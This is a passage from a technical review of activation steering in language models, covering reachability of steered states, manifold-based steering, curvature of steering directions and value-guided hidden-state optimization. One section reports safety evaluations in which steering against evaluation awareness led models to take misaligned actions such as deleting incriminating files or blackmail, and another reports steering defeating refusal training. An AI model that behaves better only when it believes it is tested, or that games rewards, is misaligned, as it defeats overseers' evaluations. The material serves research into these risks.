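If v is perpendicular to the difference between the two tokens, this holds at any strength. Recovering the original prompt therefore suggests that v does not point from one token towards another, which is what one would expect of a vector for refusal or personality. It doesn't show whether the steered state is far from natural activations overall, because at the first position SipIt compares the state only with activations that a single token produces. The same state might be much closer to activations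 from the middle of a long conversation.

The experiment adds to the theorems by showing that the steering vectors were not tiny compared with the distances between tokens. The researchers processed many candidates at once, which introduces small numerical errors, so they accepted a match if one token was about ten times closer than the next best. An activation shifted by a very small vector would have passed this test even though no prompt produces it exactly, but the steered activations failed.

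### Looking for a match among longer prompts

SipIt assumes that the matching prompt is as long as the original. To test longer prompts, Mishra's team placed 1 to 64 worked examples before a request and compared the natural activations with the steered ones at the same positions. In the Llama model, the distance between them was smallest with no examples and grew as the team added more. In the other models, the distance changed less, but adding examples still didn't bring the natural activations closer to the steered ones.

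This comparison is hard to interpret, because Euclidean distance gives every direction equal weight. A long prefix changes the topic, the context length and much else unrelated to the steering vector, so the total distance could grow even if the examples moved the activation along v by exactly the right amount. Measuring the movement along v separately from the rest would resolve this.

The researchers also tried an automatic prompt optimizer, as well as prefixes of up to 15 freely chosen vectors in place of real tokens. Neither reproduced the steered answers. When they showed the Llama model a steered answer and told it to copy the text, it did so word for word, but its activations still differed from the steered ones. The same text can therefore come from different internal states, so even if no prompt reproduces the steered activations, a prompt might still produce the same behaviour.

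### What follows from exact unreachability

Even a tiny, harmless change almost surely makes an activation unreachable by any prompt, and so does replacing it with a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction. A single step of fine-tuning also produces activations that no prompt would have produced in the original model. The theorems apply equally to a push that has no visible effect and to one that turns the output into nonsense, so they don't establish whether a steered state has low density or decodes badly. Mishra and colleagues leave open how close natural prompts can come to a steered activation.

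The theorems also treat activations as real numbers, but computers store them with limited precision, and the researchers acknowledge that their theory does not cover the effects of rounding. An activation in Llama 3.2 1B has 2,048 coordinates, so at 16 bits each there are 2³²⁷⁶⁸ possible activations. With a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, the possible prompts of 2,000 tokens outnumber them, and the model accepts prompts more than 60 times as long. Some prompts must therefore share an activation, and counting alone cannot rule out that some prompt produces a given steered activation. Even if such a prompt exists, there may be no practical way to find it.

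The paper's main advice on safety is sound even without the theorems. Successful steering shows what someone with access to a model's internals can do, which matters for models with public weights, but it does not show that a text prompt would work. In one of the paper's tests, a version of Llama 3 8B trained to resist harmful changes to its activations answered none of 572 harmful requests under a simple text-based attack but 91% of them under steering. Other text-based attacks might still succeed where this one failed.

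The paper also makes the stronger claim that no real prompt exhibits the steered behaviour, which does not follow. Because the later layers respond continuously to an activation and the output is a choice among discrete tokens, activations close to the steered one will normally lead to the same next token. To exhibit the steered behaviour, a prompt only has to produce one of these activations, or any other that gives the same output.

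### Steering and context as changes of belief

Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, emphasize what the two forms of control have in common. They describe a model as holding a degree of belief in a concept, such as the persona it should adopt. In-context learning, in which a model picks up a pattern from examples in its prompt, supplies evidence for the concept. Steering changes the prior belief. By Bayes' rule, the two effects add up in the logarithm of the odds:

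log odds = log prior odds + log likelihood ratio of the examples.

In their model, steering shifts the log odds that the language model behaves according to the concept, in proportion to the steering strength. Examples also raise the log odds, in proportion to the number of examples raised to a power below 1, so each additional example adds less. The probability of the behavior is 1/(1 + e^(−log odds)).

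This formula explains why a small increase in the log odds can cause an abrupt change in behavior. Raising the log odds from −6 to −4 increases the probability from 0.2% to 1.8%, which an observer might miss. The same increase from −1 to 1 takes the probability from 27% to 73%. Steering also changes how many examples the model needs before the abrupt change occurs.

Bigelow and colleagues tested the model on five personas, including one that believes life has no meaning. For each persona, they asked a language model 1,000 questions about whether it would make a given statement, and measured the probabilities of "Yes" and "No" with up to 128 examples in the prompt. In Llama 3.1 8B, predictions for steering strengths left out of the fit had an average correlation of 0.98 with the measured probabilities. The researchers also tested Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B.

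Mishra's team calls the belief account a useful abstraction but argues that steering and in-context learning are not equivalent inside the model. Both positions can be correct, because the belief account predicts one number, the odds of one answer over another, while an activation has thousands of coordinates. A prompt and a steering vector can produce the same odds with different activations. Agreement on yes-or-no questions is also a limited test, since a model might give the right probabilities for one word and still lose coherence over a long answer.

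### Steering as a tool in safety evaluations

Developers often test a model's safety with invented scenarios. A model with evaluation awareness recognizes these tests and may behave better in them than in real use. To investigate this, researchers can steer against the model's internal representation of being tested and measure whether its behaviour gets worse.

Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card* reports a steering experiment with 14 vectors. Ten were sparse autoencoder features, with labels such as "fake or suspicious content". The other four came from pairs of contrasting prompts, such as one announcing a fictional scenario and one announcing a real scenario. The researchers steered against each vector at every token position, chose the steering strength by trial and error, and excluded garbled answers.

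The main test used 100 honeypot prompts, which give the model a chance to do something wrong, such as deleting evidence. Without steering, Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned that it might be in a test in more than 80% of cases and never took a misaligned action. Every steering vector made it mention this less often. Some vectors also caused misaligned actions, in at most 8–9% of cases, but most vectors had rates of 0% or 1–5%. The older Claude Sonnet 4 took such actions about 11% of the time without steering.

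Any sufficiently strong push might disrupt the model's safety behaviour, so Anthropic checked whether general damage could explain this result. It tested ten random autoencoder features of the same length as the chosen ones. The random features reduced mentions of testing by less and caused no misaligned actions, which is good evidence against general damage for the autoencoder features. The control is weaker for the four contrast vectors, because Anthropic did not scale them to the same length.

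Damage from steering may still have contributed in individual cases. In one scenario, the steered model completed its routine tasks and then deleted incriminating files without discussing whether it should. Anthropic notes that misaligned answers without steering usually include such reasoning, and that steering may have impaired the model's ability to reason.

The effect also depended on the scenario. Misaligned actions rose from zero to a few percent on 50 prompts about sabotaging research and stayed at zero in a test about financial crime. In longer simulated conversations, Anthropic had to use weaker steering to keep the model coherent, but the strongest vectors still increased concerning behaviour clearly more than random features did.

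Later work suggests the choice of control vector matters a great deal. The UK AI Security Institute repeated the method on GLM-5, an open-weight model, in a scenario where the model can resort to blackmail. *UK AISI Team Finds Control Steering Vectors Skew GLM-5 Alignment Tests*, an AI-generated news summary by Smith, reports that a control vector for placing a book on the top or bottom shelf changed the blackmail rate about as much as a vector for evaluation awareness. The institute's researchers still thought Anthropic's experiments probably reveal a real effect.

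By contrast, a quick replication in the discussion of *steering towards automated grading degrades alignment* used Gaussian noise as its control vector. The noise raised a power-seeking score only from 19 to 24, while the vector under study raised it to 33. The two results may be compatible, because in thousands of dimensions Gaussian noise is almost perpendicular to most directions that affect the model's behaviour. The difference between two real sentences probably lies along directions in which natural activations vary, so even an unrelated pair of sentences is a stricter control than noise.

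Steering with any of these vectors, including the random ones that caused no misaligned actions, almost surely leads to a state that no prompt produces exactly. Researchers therefore can't use reachability to decide which of these experiments to trust. A steered state is useful for a safety test if the model behaves there as it would in deployment, which researchers can check in two ways.

One way to check a steering result is to look for the same relationship without steering. Anthropic examined 1,000 answers that an earlier version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave to its honeypot prompts. Among the answers that did not mention a test, the activity of the evaluation-awareness features predicted misaligned actions slightly better than chance. Real prompts produced these activations, so the finding cannot be an artefact of steering, but the features explained only a small part of the variation.

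Steering can also be tested on a model whose behaviour in deployment is known in advance. *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models To Act Like They Are Deployed* describes a model trained to write Python type hints (labels for the kinds of data a program uses) during evaluation but not in deployment. Steering against evaluation awareness made it act as if deployed. Steering can therefore reveal deployment behaviour even though no prompt can reach the steered states. This result may not carry over to other models, since *Linear Control of Test Awareness Reveals Differential Compliance in Reasoning Models* (2025) reports that the effect of test awareness on safety varied across open models.

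Anthropic has continued to use the method, including in its *System Card* for Claude Mythos Preview, published in April 2026. According to a summary titled *Evaluation Awareness*, steering against evaluation awareness made the model more willing to cooperate with misuse but had little effect on deception or power-seeking.

In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) criticizes the system card for the more recent Claude Mythos 5.2 for giving little or no estimate of how awareness changes the model's behaviour. Anthropic found internal signs that awareness had shaped a substantive choice in 43% of audit transcripts, up from 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. That figure measures how often awareness influenced the model, but not whether its choices would have been worse without it.

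## Steering at rising strength, along straight and curved paths

Steered states are almost always unreachable, whatever the strength, so reachability cannot explain why weak steering usually leaves a model coherent while strong steering often makes it write nonsense. The usual explanation is that strong steering moves activations away from the region where most natural ones lie. A recent alternative is that the later layers respond too strongly to a few directions within the steering vector.

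### Preference and utility

Xu and colleagues measured how preference and utility change as steering gets stronger. In a short restaurant review task, fluent praise shows a high preference for positive sentiment and a fluent complaint shows a low one, but both have high utility. Incoherent text about food has low utility whatever its sentiment.

Each question q comes with two matched answers, A₊, which shows the target trait, and A₋, which shows its opposite. The researchers assume that preference and utility are independent, so that

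P(A₊|q) = P(u|q) · P(+|q) and P(A₋|q) = P(u|q) · P(−|q).

Here P(u|q) is the probability that the model does the task properly, and P(+|q) and P(−|q) add up to 1. Dividing the two equations cancels the shared factor, and adding them recovers it. This gives

preference log odds = log[P(A₊|q) / P(A₋|q)],

utility log odds = log[S / (1 − S)], where S = P(A₊|q) + P(A₋|q).

Suppose the unsteered model gives the two answers probabilities of 6% and 2%. The preference log odds are then 1.1 and the utility log odds are −2.4. If steering changes the probabilities to 7.6% and 0.4%, preference rises to 2.9 and utility stays the same. If it changes them to 3% and 0.2%, preference rises to 2.7 but utility falls to −3.4.

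This definition of utility is narrow because it counts only two particular texts, so a steered model that would write an equally good review in different words loses utility by this measure.

The team tested the instruction-tuned versions of Gemma 2 9B, at layer 20, and Qwen 2.5 7B, at layer 14, on questions about psychopathy, power-seeking and ten concepts from AxBench, a steering benchmark. They used steering vectors and two kinds of fine-tuning that change one weight matrix. They scaled each vector or weight change by an adjustable factor m, which for a vector is the steering strength.

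All three methods give curves of similar shape. The log odds of preference typically rise in a straight line near m = 0, as in the belief model of Bigelow and colleagues, then the curve bends and finally flattens. Utility peaks near m = 0, declines as steering gets stronger in either direction, and eventually levels off. In some cases slight steering raises utility, so the unsteered model is not always exactly at the peak.

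### Validity decay

To explain these curves, Xu's team use their assumption that validity falls with distance from the manifold. They write D(m) for the average validity at strength m, and for positive strengths they choose the form

D(m) = (1 + (m − m₊)²/L₊)^(−p₊).

D equals 1 at m = m₊, which they interpret as the strength at which the line of steered activations crosses the manifold. L₊ determines how far steering can go before validity drops noticeably, and p₊ determines how steeply it drops. Negative strengths have three parameters of their own. The predicted log odds are

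preference = (a·m + c) · D(m) + b,

utility = c′ · D(m) + b′.

While D is close to 1, preference rises linearly with steering strength m. The slope a is large if the steering vector points along the model's internal direction for the trait. At high strengths, a·m·D(m) changes in proportion to m^(1 − 2p₊), so further steering brings preference back towards b if p₊ is greater than ½, and preference levels off if p₊ is exactly ½. The utility formula has no a·m term because the team assumes that the steering vector is nearly perpendicular to the direction for utility. Under this assumption, only the loss of validity can change utility.

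These formulas fit well, with R² (the share of variation that a curve explains) above 0.95 in most settings for preference and typically above 0.97 for utility. But the preference formula has nine adjustable parameters and the utility formula has eight, which is a lot for such simple shapes.

The team also fitted the curves on training questions and used them to predict the results on new ones. For steering vectors, the utility predictions had an R² of at least 0.96 in 17 of 18 cases and 0.37 in the other. The R² of the preference predictions ranged from −0.14 to 0.99, where a negative value means that predicting the average every time would have been more accurate. Some predictions for fine-tuned weights were far worse, with an R² as low as −12 on AxBench, where each concept had only eight test questions.

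Even a perfect fit would not show that steering had left a manifold, because Xu's team never located one or measured an activation's distance from it. They obtained m₊ by fitting the curve rather than locating it in the data. Any damage that grows smoothly with strength would produce a similar curve. The team also used the analysis to design SPLIT, an objective for training steering vectors while protecting utility.

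### A straight path between two distributions

Testing the explanation requires fitting a manifold to the activations themselves. *The Shape of Beliefs* (Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues, 2026) does this for Llama 3.2 1B, using prompts of whole numbers drawn from a normal distribution. The model has a separate token for every number from 0 to 999, so its next-token probabilities directly give its predicted distribution for the next number. After about 100 numbers, this prediction closely matches the distribution the numbers were drawn from.

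The team varied the lists' mean from 300 to 700 and kept the standard deviation at 100. The activations lay along a smooth, clearly bent curve. The researchers took activations from lists with a mean of 300 and added half the difference between the average activations for 700 and 300. Ideally, the model would then predict numbers with a mean of 500 and the same standard deviation. But when the steered predictions reached a mean of 500, they were much too spread out. Predictions stayed considerably closer to the target when the team moved the activations along a spline, a smooth curve through the averages for the different means. The team shows this comparison only in plots, without a summary number.

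Normal distributions do not by themselves make a straight path fail. With a fixed standard deviation σ, the log probability of a number x is μx/σ², plus a term that does not depend on the mean μ and a term that is the same for every x. The ideal token scores therefore move in a straight line as μ changes, and the midpoint between the scores for means of 300 and 700 gives exactly the desired distribution, with a mean of 500. The team describes the intervention for last-layer activations, where only a normalization and a matrix multiplication remain before the scores. The bend must therefore come from the normalization or from differences between Llama's predictions and true normal distributions, for example in the tails.

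An overly broad prediction doesn't necessarily mean the state is unnatural either, because ordinary prompts can make the model similarly uncertain. In another experiment, the numbers switched from a mean of 300 to 700 after 1,000 entries. The mean of the model's prediction adjusted quickly, but its spread widened and took about 300 tokens to recover. The straight path leaves the curve for a standard deviation of 100, but it may pass close to natural activations that represent more uncertainty.

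Sarfati and colleagues also steered with the directions that linear classifiers use to recognize the mean. A fixed direction again made the predictions too broad. A direction that turned gradually kept the spread steady, but only for means between about 300 and 500.

### Why the middle of a chord is not a day

*Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* covers days of the week, months, letters and ages, which all have a known order. The researchers asked Llama 3.1 8B questions such as "What day is four days after Monday?" They combined seven starting days with seven intervals to make 49 prompts.

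They recorded the activation at the last token in layer 28 and kept the 64 directions in which the activations varied most. They then averaged the activations of all prompts with the same correct answer, which gave one centroid for each day. The seven centroids formed a nearly circular loop in calendar order, and the team drew a closed spline through them.

If the seven days are evenly spaced on a circle of radius 1, neighbouring days are 360/7 ≈ 51.4 degrees apart, and Monday and Thursday are about 154 degrees apart. A straight path from Monday to Thursday leaves the circle, and its midpoint is only 0.22 from the centre. The midpoint of the arc between them is on the circle, halfway between Tuesday and Wednesday.

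| Day | Distance from the chord's midpoint | Distance from the arc's midpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Tuesday, Wednesday | 0.81 | 0.45 |
| Monday, Thursday | 0.97 | 1.25 |
| Friday, Sunday | 1.15 | 1.80 |
| Saturday | 1.22 | 2.00 |

The arc's midpoint is clearly closest to Tuesday and Wednesday. Neighbouring days are only 0.87 apart, but the chord's midpoint is far from every day and almost equally far from all of them, so it barely indicates any part of the week. Averaging the activations for Monday and Thursday therefore cancels most of the information about the day instead of producing a day in between.

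Short chords do much less harm. The midpoint between Monday and Wednesday is 0.38 from Tuesday and 0.78 from each endpoint, so it still indicates Tuesday. A straight path approximates the curve reasonably well if the curve bends little between the endpoints.

### Comparing activations with outputs

The researchers fitted a second curve to the model's outputs. For each prompt, they recorded the probabilities of the seven days and grouped the remaining probability as "other". They averaged these distributions across prompts with the same correct answer, then took the square root of each probability so that straight-line distance would be a sensible measure of how much two distributions differ. The output curve is a spline through the seven resulting points. It is also a loop, because the model puts most of its probability on the right day and much of the rest on neighbouring days.

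Distances along the activation curve correlated closely with distances along the output curve (0.99 for weekdays). To test whether the geometry affects behaviour, the team replaced the last token's activation with each of 50 points along a path from one day to another and averaged the outputs over 16 prompts.

On the curved path, probability moved steadily from Monday through Tuesday and Wednesday to Thursday. On the straight path, it jumped between non-adjacent days, which the researchers call "teleportation". Near the middle of the straight path, unrelated tokens sometimes had more probability than any single day.

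To compare the paths numerically, the team measured how far each output p was from the closest distribution q on the output curve, using

d(p, q) = −log Σᵢ √(pᵢqᵢ),

and added up the distances along the path. They call the total the output energy, and a low total means that the outputs resemble natural ones.

| Task | Correlation with output distances, curved / straight | Output energy, curved / straight | Match between pullback and curve, pullback / straight line (R²) |
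|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.99 / 0.89 | 0.34 / 0.93 | 0.77 / 0.42 |
| Months | 0.89 / 0.53 | 0.36 / 1.09 | 0.75 / 0.32 |
| Letters | 0.999 / 0.71 | 2.42 / 6.95 | 0.78 / 0.23 |
| Ages | 0.999 / 0.36 | 5.21 / 13.49 | 0.47 / 0.24 |

Output energy was about 2.8 times lower on the curved paths. For weekdays, though, even the straight path mostly stayed close to natural outputs. Its total of 0.93 over 50 points averages 0.019 per point, whereas an even split between two days is 0.35 away from complete certainty about one of them. The straight path must therefore depart from natural outputs either slightly throughout or strongly at only a few points. For ages, the average departure was much larger, at 0.27.

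The two paths also differed in how much of the activation the researchers replaced. They replaced all of it on the straight path, but on the curved path they replaced only its 64 main components and kept the rest of the prompt's own activation. Some of the straight path's higher energy may come from losing the information outside those components. A straight path within the same 64 components would have isolated the effect of the curve.

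The spline between the weekday centroids is interpolated, because no question in the dataset has an answer between, say, Tuesday and Wednesday. The output curve used to judge it is interpolated too. The gaps between the 91 age centroids are much smaller. A single loop also doesn't contain all natural activations about weekdays. When the team asked Llama 3.1 70B to add as many as 20 days to a weekday, the model was less certain for larger additions, and grouping the activations by the number of days added revealed several concentric circles.

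The difference between straight and curved paths also appeared outside these four tasks. The team trained a small video model on a simulated car in a valley, then steered the model's internal state from one car position to another. The curved path moved the car smoothly up the hill, while the straight one produced blurred or ambiguous cars before a sudden jump. In a language task, Llama learned the layout of a five-by-five grid of words from its prompt. Steering along a fitted surface changed the horizontal or vertical position with little effect on the other.

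### Pullback: from outputs to activations

In the reverse procedure, called pullback, the researchers choose a path along the output curve and search for activations that produce it. They pick 20 target distributions between two days, begin with the straight line between the days' activation centroids, and adjust that line until the model's outputs match the targets as closely as possible. The search uses no information about the shape of the activation curve. The path could stay close to the straight line if natural outputs did not require a curved one.

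The optimized paths bent towards the activation curve (last column of the table). For weekdays, their R² with the curve was 0.77, against 0.42 for the straight line. This is better evidence than the energy comparison, because the outputs alone determine which way the path bends.

But two constraints helped keep the search near natural activations. It could move only in the 32 directions along which the task's activations vary most. For months, letters and ages, the researchers also penalized unusual vector lengths, to keep the optimizer out of what they call a "high-norm shortcut basin". They evidently expected that activations of abnormal length could also produce the desired outputs. If they were right, an activation can produce those outputs without being near the curve. The R² also ignores any movement in directions outside those the curve spans. Pullback therefore shows that following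 the natural curve is one good way to get natural outputs, but not that it is the only way.

### Curvature as a rival explanation

Azizi, Fayyazi and colleagues (2026), in *The Sharp Directions Are Against You*, explain failures of steering without a manifold. They ask how sensitive the model's output is to small changes in the steering vector v. Their loss L(v) is the average of −log p(y), where y is a token that signals the desired behaviour, such as "Great" for positive sentiment. A small change δ in the vector changes the loss by approximately

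g·δ + ½ δᵀHδ,

where g is the gradient and H, which they call the steering Hessian, is the matrix of second derivatives. The eigenvectors of H with the largest eigenvalues, ignoring sign, are the "sharp" directions, in which the loss curves most strongly.

The chain rule gives

H = α² · E[JᵀCJ + R].

J measures how the token scores change with the activation, C = diag(p) − ppᵀ depends on the token probabilities p, and R accounts for the curvature of the later layers. The researchers expect the JᵀCJ term to dominate. If it does, a direction is sharp mainly because the later layers turn a small movement along it into a large change in the scores. The formula has no term for where natural activations lie.

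The team tested Qwen 2.5 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B on sentiment, sycophancy, toxicity and refusal, with three layers per model and task, for a total of 36 conditions. In each condition, they estimated H from 12 prompts, kept only the part of an ordinary difference-of-means vector that lay in the 15 sharpest directions, rescaled it and steered with it. The desired token was then less likely than an opposing token on 53% to 100% of inputs. The researchers conclude that sharp directions reverse the intended behaviour in every condition.

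"Reverse" is too strong a word for many of these results. The test compares the two tokens only after steering, so an input counts even if the unsteered model already preferred the opposing token. Random directions had rates of 60–86% in most conditions. Only the highest rates, such as the 99–100% for refusal and sycophancy in Llama, are clearly above that range.

The curvature term ½ δᵀHδ is the same for δ and −δ, which also suggests disruption instead of reversal. The longer answers support this too. By the token test, the sharp part of the refusal vector made Qwen and Llama less likely to refuse, but when the team steered with it on harmless requests, both models refused 95–97% of them. When the team flipped the sign, Llama refused every harmful request, often by repeating one phrase over and over.

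Removing the sharp directions gives stronger evidence. They held only 1–5% of the vector's squared length, so the cosine between the old and new vectors, which is √(1 − ε) for a share ε, was at least 0.97. Yet the cleaned vector worked better than the original in all 25 conditions in which the models wrote full answers. Without steering, Qwen refused 78% of harmful requests. A vector meant to strengthen refusal lowered this to 36–44%, while the cleaned version raised it to 88–98%. In Llama, removing 2.6% of the squared length reduced the difference between steered and unsteered next-token probabilities by a factor of three to four.

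This result is hard to explain by distance alone. The cleaned vector is less than 3% shorter than the original, so it moves the activation almost as far, but it reduces validity much less. A manifold account that treats all directions equally would predict nearly the same loss for both vectors.

Distance measured against natural variation might still explain the failure. If natural activations hardly vary along the sharp directions, even a small component there takes the activation far outside the usual range. Azizi and colleagues compared the 15 sharpest directions with the 15 directions of greatest natural variation in one layer of Qwen, and the two sets overlapped no more than random ones would. This shows that activations don't vary most along the sharp directions, but not how much they vary there. The two explanations could describe the same failure if the later layers respond too strongly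 mainly to movements that were rare in training. Measuring the natural spread of activations along each sharp direction would help test the distance explanation.

The method is also a limited guide to strong steering, because H describes small changes around a steering strength of 1, while the full answers were generated at strengths of 3 and 5. Removing more directions is not always better, since some of them carry part of the intended effect.

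### From weekdays to honesty

Steering towards a trait such as honesty usually fails in a different place from steering between weekdays. A path from Monday to Thursday lies between two groups of natural activations, and a straight path fails in the middle. Trait steering often pushes past the average activation of the examples that show the trait, because a weaker push has too little effect. The declining utility that Xu and colleagues measured at high strengths may therefore have little to do with cutting across a curve. A spline doesn't help much beyond its last centroid, because no data determine its path there.

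Honesty also lacks the features that made the weekday experiment possible. Days have a known order, every answer is a single token, and prompts for each day are easy to write. Honesty has no agreed scale, and whether an answer is honest may depend on several sentences. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* lists refusal, sycophancy and persuasion as concepts that still need testing. It suggests that such traits may involve several geometric structures at once, or something other than a manifold.

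The personas of Bigelow and colleagues and the linear stage in Xu's curves suggest that straight-line steering works for some traits over a limited range. The path for those traits may be nearly straight, but these results don't establish that, because the odds can change steadily while the activation drifts in other directions.

The sycophancy task of Azizi and colleagues, which measures whether a model corrects a user's misconception, comes closest to a test of honesty. In all three models, the difference-of-means vector pushed the first token the wrong way at most of the layers tested, and removing the sharp directions reduced the loss of honesty in full answers. In layer 14 of Llama, removing five directions worked best, but it only restored the honesty score to 0.765, its value without steering. Removing 25 lowered the score to 0.698, below that of the original vector.

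A curved path would help with steering honesty only if researchers could first find the activations it should pass through. They would need prompts that reliably produce several degrees of honesty. They could then check whether the average activations for each degree form a curve, and whether steering along that curve gives better answers than steering along a straight line between its ends.

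## Optimizing a language model's hidden states against a learned value

A steering vector usually stays the same throughout an answer. A more flexible method searches for a new change to the hidden state at every token, guided by a value function that predicts how well the finished answer will score. This is the closest language-model counterpart of latent molecule search, with the hidden state in place of the latent vector and the value function in place of the property predictor.

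### RE-Control step by step

Kong, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning Large Language Models with Representation Editing*, introduced a method of this kind called RE-Control. They borrow from control theory, which studies how to push a changing system towards a goal. The state s_t is what the language model has computed by token t, and the push is a vector u_t that the method adds to it. In the experiments, the method changes only the last layer's output o_t, so the model draws the next token from

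softmax(W(o_t + u_t)),

where the matrix W turns the output into token scores.

A reward model scores only finished responses, so the method needs an estimate of the final reward at earlier tokens. For the unsteered model, the correct value function V satisfies the Bellman equation:

V(s_t) = E[V(s_{t+1})] while the response continues, and V(s_t) = r at its last token,

where r is the reward. In other words, the value of a state is the average value one token later. To train V, the team sampled one response for each training prompt and recorded the hidden state at every token. A three-layer network then learned to minimize the squared difference between V(s_t) and its target, which is V(s_{t+1}) or, at the last token, r. Each training step holds the target fixed, so earlier predictions move towards later ones and information about the reward spreads back from the end of the response.

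When the model answers a new prompt, the method starts at each token with u_t = 0 and repeats the update

u_t ← u_t + α∇V(s_t + u_t)

n times, where α is the step size. For Vicuna-7B, an open chat model, the team used α = 0.5 and 30 updates. The model then picks a token, and the search starts again at the next one.

The method's stated objective is to maximize the expected reward minus λ‖u_t‖² summed over all tokens, which penalizes large changes. The actual update omits this penalty, so Kong's team relies on a small step size and a limited number of updates to keep u_t short, but its length also depends on how steep V is.

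### Higher rewards, then over-optimization

The researchers tested RE-Control on HH-RLHF, a dataset of conversations with human judgements of helpfulness and harmlessness. It raised Vicuna's average reward from 5.894 to 6.214. GPT-4 compared Vicuna's answers to 300 prompts with the preferred answers in the dataset, and RE-Control raised Vicuna's win rate from 57.6% to 75.6%. The win rate was 64.3% with a fixed steering vector and 66.0% with a prompt asking for helpful, polite answers. RE-Control also slightly raised diversity, which falls when a text repeats itself, and coherence, the similarity between prompt and answer.

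Kong and colleagues then varied the step size and the number of updates. Increasing the step size raised the reward up to a point, then lowered it. With more updates, the reward rose, fell and rose again, while coherence and diversity dropped to nearly zero. They regard this collapse as evidence of over-optimization. They chose the final settings by the sum of reward, coherence and diversity on separate prompts, so the good results depend on stopping the optimization in time.

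The fall and the second rise in reward suggest different failures. During the fall, increasing V no longer produced text that the reward model scored highly, even though V is meant to predict that score. During the second rise, the text became repetitive and unrelated to the prompt, so the reward model was probably scoring bad text too highly.

### Wrong values and fooled reward models

RE-Control's weak point is that it trains V only on hidden states from the unsteered model, then uses it to score altered states during the search. Like other learned scorers, V may be wrong on those altered states even if it is accurate on every natural one.

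Because RE-Control changes only the last layer, it is possible to say what the correct value of an altered state would be. The change affects the rest of the response only through the choice of the next token. Let Q(y) be the expected reward if the next token is y and the model continues without steering. The true value of the altered state is then

Σ_y p_u(y) · Q(y),

where p_u(y) is the probability of y after the change. This is a weighted average, so it cannot exceed Q for the best token. If the possible next tokens lead to expected rewards between 5 and 7, no change to the state is worth more than 7. An ordinary neural network has no such ceiling, and gradient ascent may push its output well above 7.

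The formula also shows that altered activations do not accumulate in this version of RE-Control, because the model computes a natural activation from the text so far at each new token. The text can still drift, and after enough steering it may be unlike anything the unsteered model would write.

A bad answer can get a high score because the value estimate V is wrong or because the reward model is wrong. If V rises but the reward of the finished text does not, the value estimate is wrong. If the reward rises while independent judges like the text less, the reward model is wrong. To measure the error of V directly, one could alter hidden states by different distances, let the unsteered model finish each response many times, and compare the average reward with V. Kong's team did not make this comparison.

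Their experiments include a useful control called controlled decoding. The version below uses the same value function to score candidate next tokens and doesn't change any hidden states.

| Model | Method | Average reward | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | Unsteered | 5.894 | 57.6% |
| Vicuna-7B | Controlled decoding | 6.105 | 74.6% |
| Vicuna-7B | RE-Control | 6.214 | 75.6% |
| Falcon-7B | Unsteered | 3.439 | 42.3% |
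| Falcon-7B | Controlled decoding | 4.397 | 49.6% |
| Falcon-7B | RE-Control | 3.512 | 58.0% |

The two methods did about equally well on Vicuna, differing by one percentage point, or three answers out of 300. Querying V at altered states therefore did no visible harm at the chosen settings, and RE-Control was much faster (0.85 hours against 32). On Falcon, controlled decoding raised the reward 13 times as much as RE-Control did but won fewer comparisons. Kong's team suspects over-optimization. If so, altered states cannot be the cause, because controlled decoding doesn't alter them, and the reward model is the more likely source of the error.

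### Adding preferences to the value function

Ashrafi, Jauregi Unanue and Piccardi (2026), in *Pref-CTRL*, keep RE-Control's search but change how the value function learns. They add two terms to its training loss:

−log σ(V(s₊) − V(s₋)) and (V(s) − V(s₊))².

Here s₊ and s₋ are the final states for the preferred and rejected answers to a prompt, s is the final state of the model's own answer, and σ is the logistic function. The first term, the margin loss, trains V to rank the preferred answer above the rejected one. The second term, the regularizer, keeps the value of the model's own answer close to that of the preferred answer.

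Ashrafi's team added the regularizer to prevent over-optimization, but it limits differences in value, not the distance that the search can move. The model produces all three states naturally while reading or writing text, so V is still not trained on altered states. The search again relies on the step size and the number of updates to limit how far it moves. In a test with Hermes 3 8B, the reward peaked at a step size of 0.5 and at 100 updates, and larger values of either lowered it.

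With Vicuna on HH-RLHF, Pref-CTRL's average reward was −5.288, compared with −5.408 for RE-Control. These rewards are on a different scale from Kong's because they come from a different reward model. When three language models judged the answers, Pref-CTRL's win rates were 0.2 to 1.3 points higher than RE-Control's. On questions from Reddit, they were 0.2 to 6.7 points higher, depending on the judge.

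The version with only the margin loss may have exploited flaws in the reward model. On HH-RLHF, it raised Vicuna's reward to −5.358, but all three judges gave it win rates 0.9 to 2.9 points lower than RE-Control's. Ashrafi and colleagues suggest that the margin loss can cause reward hacking. The differences are small for a test of 1,000 prompts, though the judges agree on the direction.

### Scoring text instead of hidden states

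Some methods avoid a value function altogether by scoring the text that the altered states produce. Yuan, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-time Alignment in Continuous Space*, optimize the token scores of a whole response at once. Their method, SEA, seeks responses y to a prompt x with a high value of

log p_ref(y|x) + αr(x, y).

The first term is the log probability of the response under the original model, which restrains the search. The second is the reward, weighted by α. Each update follows the gradient of this sum and adds random noise. Because the reward model scores discrete tokens, the gradient comes from a smooth approximation. At the end, the language model rewrites the result to remove repetition and complete unfinished sentences.

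On AdvBench, a set of harmful requests, SEA reduced the share of harmful answers from a 1-billion-parameter Llama model from 66.0% to 5.6%. Best-of-N, which picks the highest-scoring of 64 ordinary answers, reduced it only to 43.9%. Removing the likelihood term from SEA raised the share to 12.7% and lowered the average reward, so this constraint helped the search. Without the reward gradient, the share still fell from 66.0% to 19.6%. Yuan's team attributes this to random exploration, though the final rewriting may also have contributed.

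To check for reward hacking, the team used outside language models to judge the answers. GPT-4o gave SEA a win rate of 90%, compared with 75% for the best of 256 ordinary answers, and two other judges also favored SEA. This is good evidence that SEA was not simply exploiting flaws in the reward model.

The team's second check, the KL divergence from the original model, is less convincing because its figures for SEA (3.91) and the best of 128 answers (3.86) are probably not comparable. The best-of-N figures match the formula log N − (N − 1)/N, which applies to a whole response. The SEA figure is probably an average per token. In one of the paper's examples, SEA changed the token distribution by a KL divergence of about 5 at most positions, which would add up to about 250 over the roughly 50 positions in the response.

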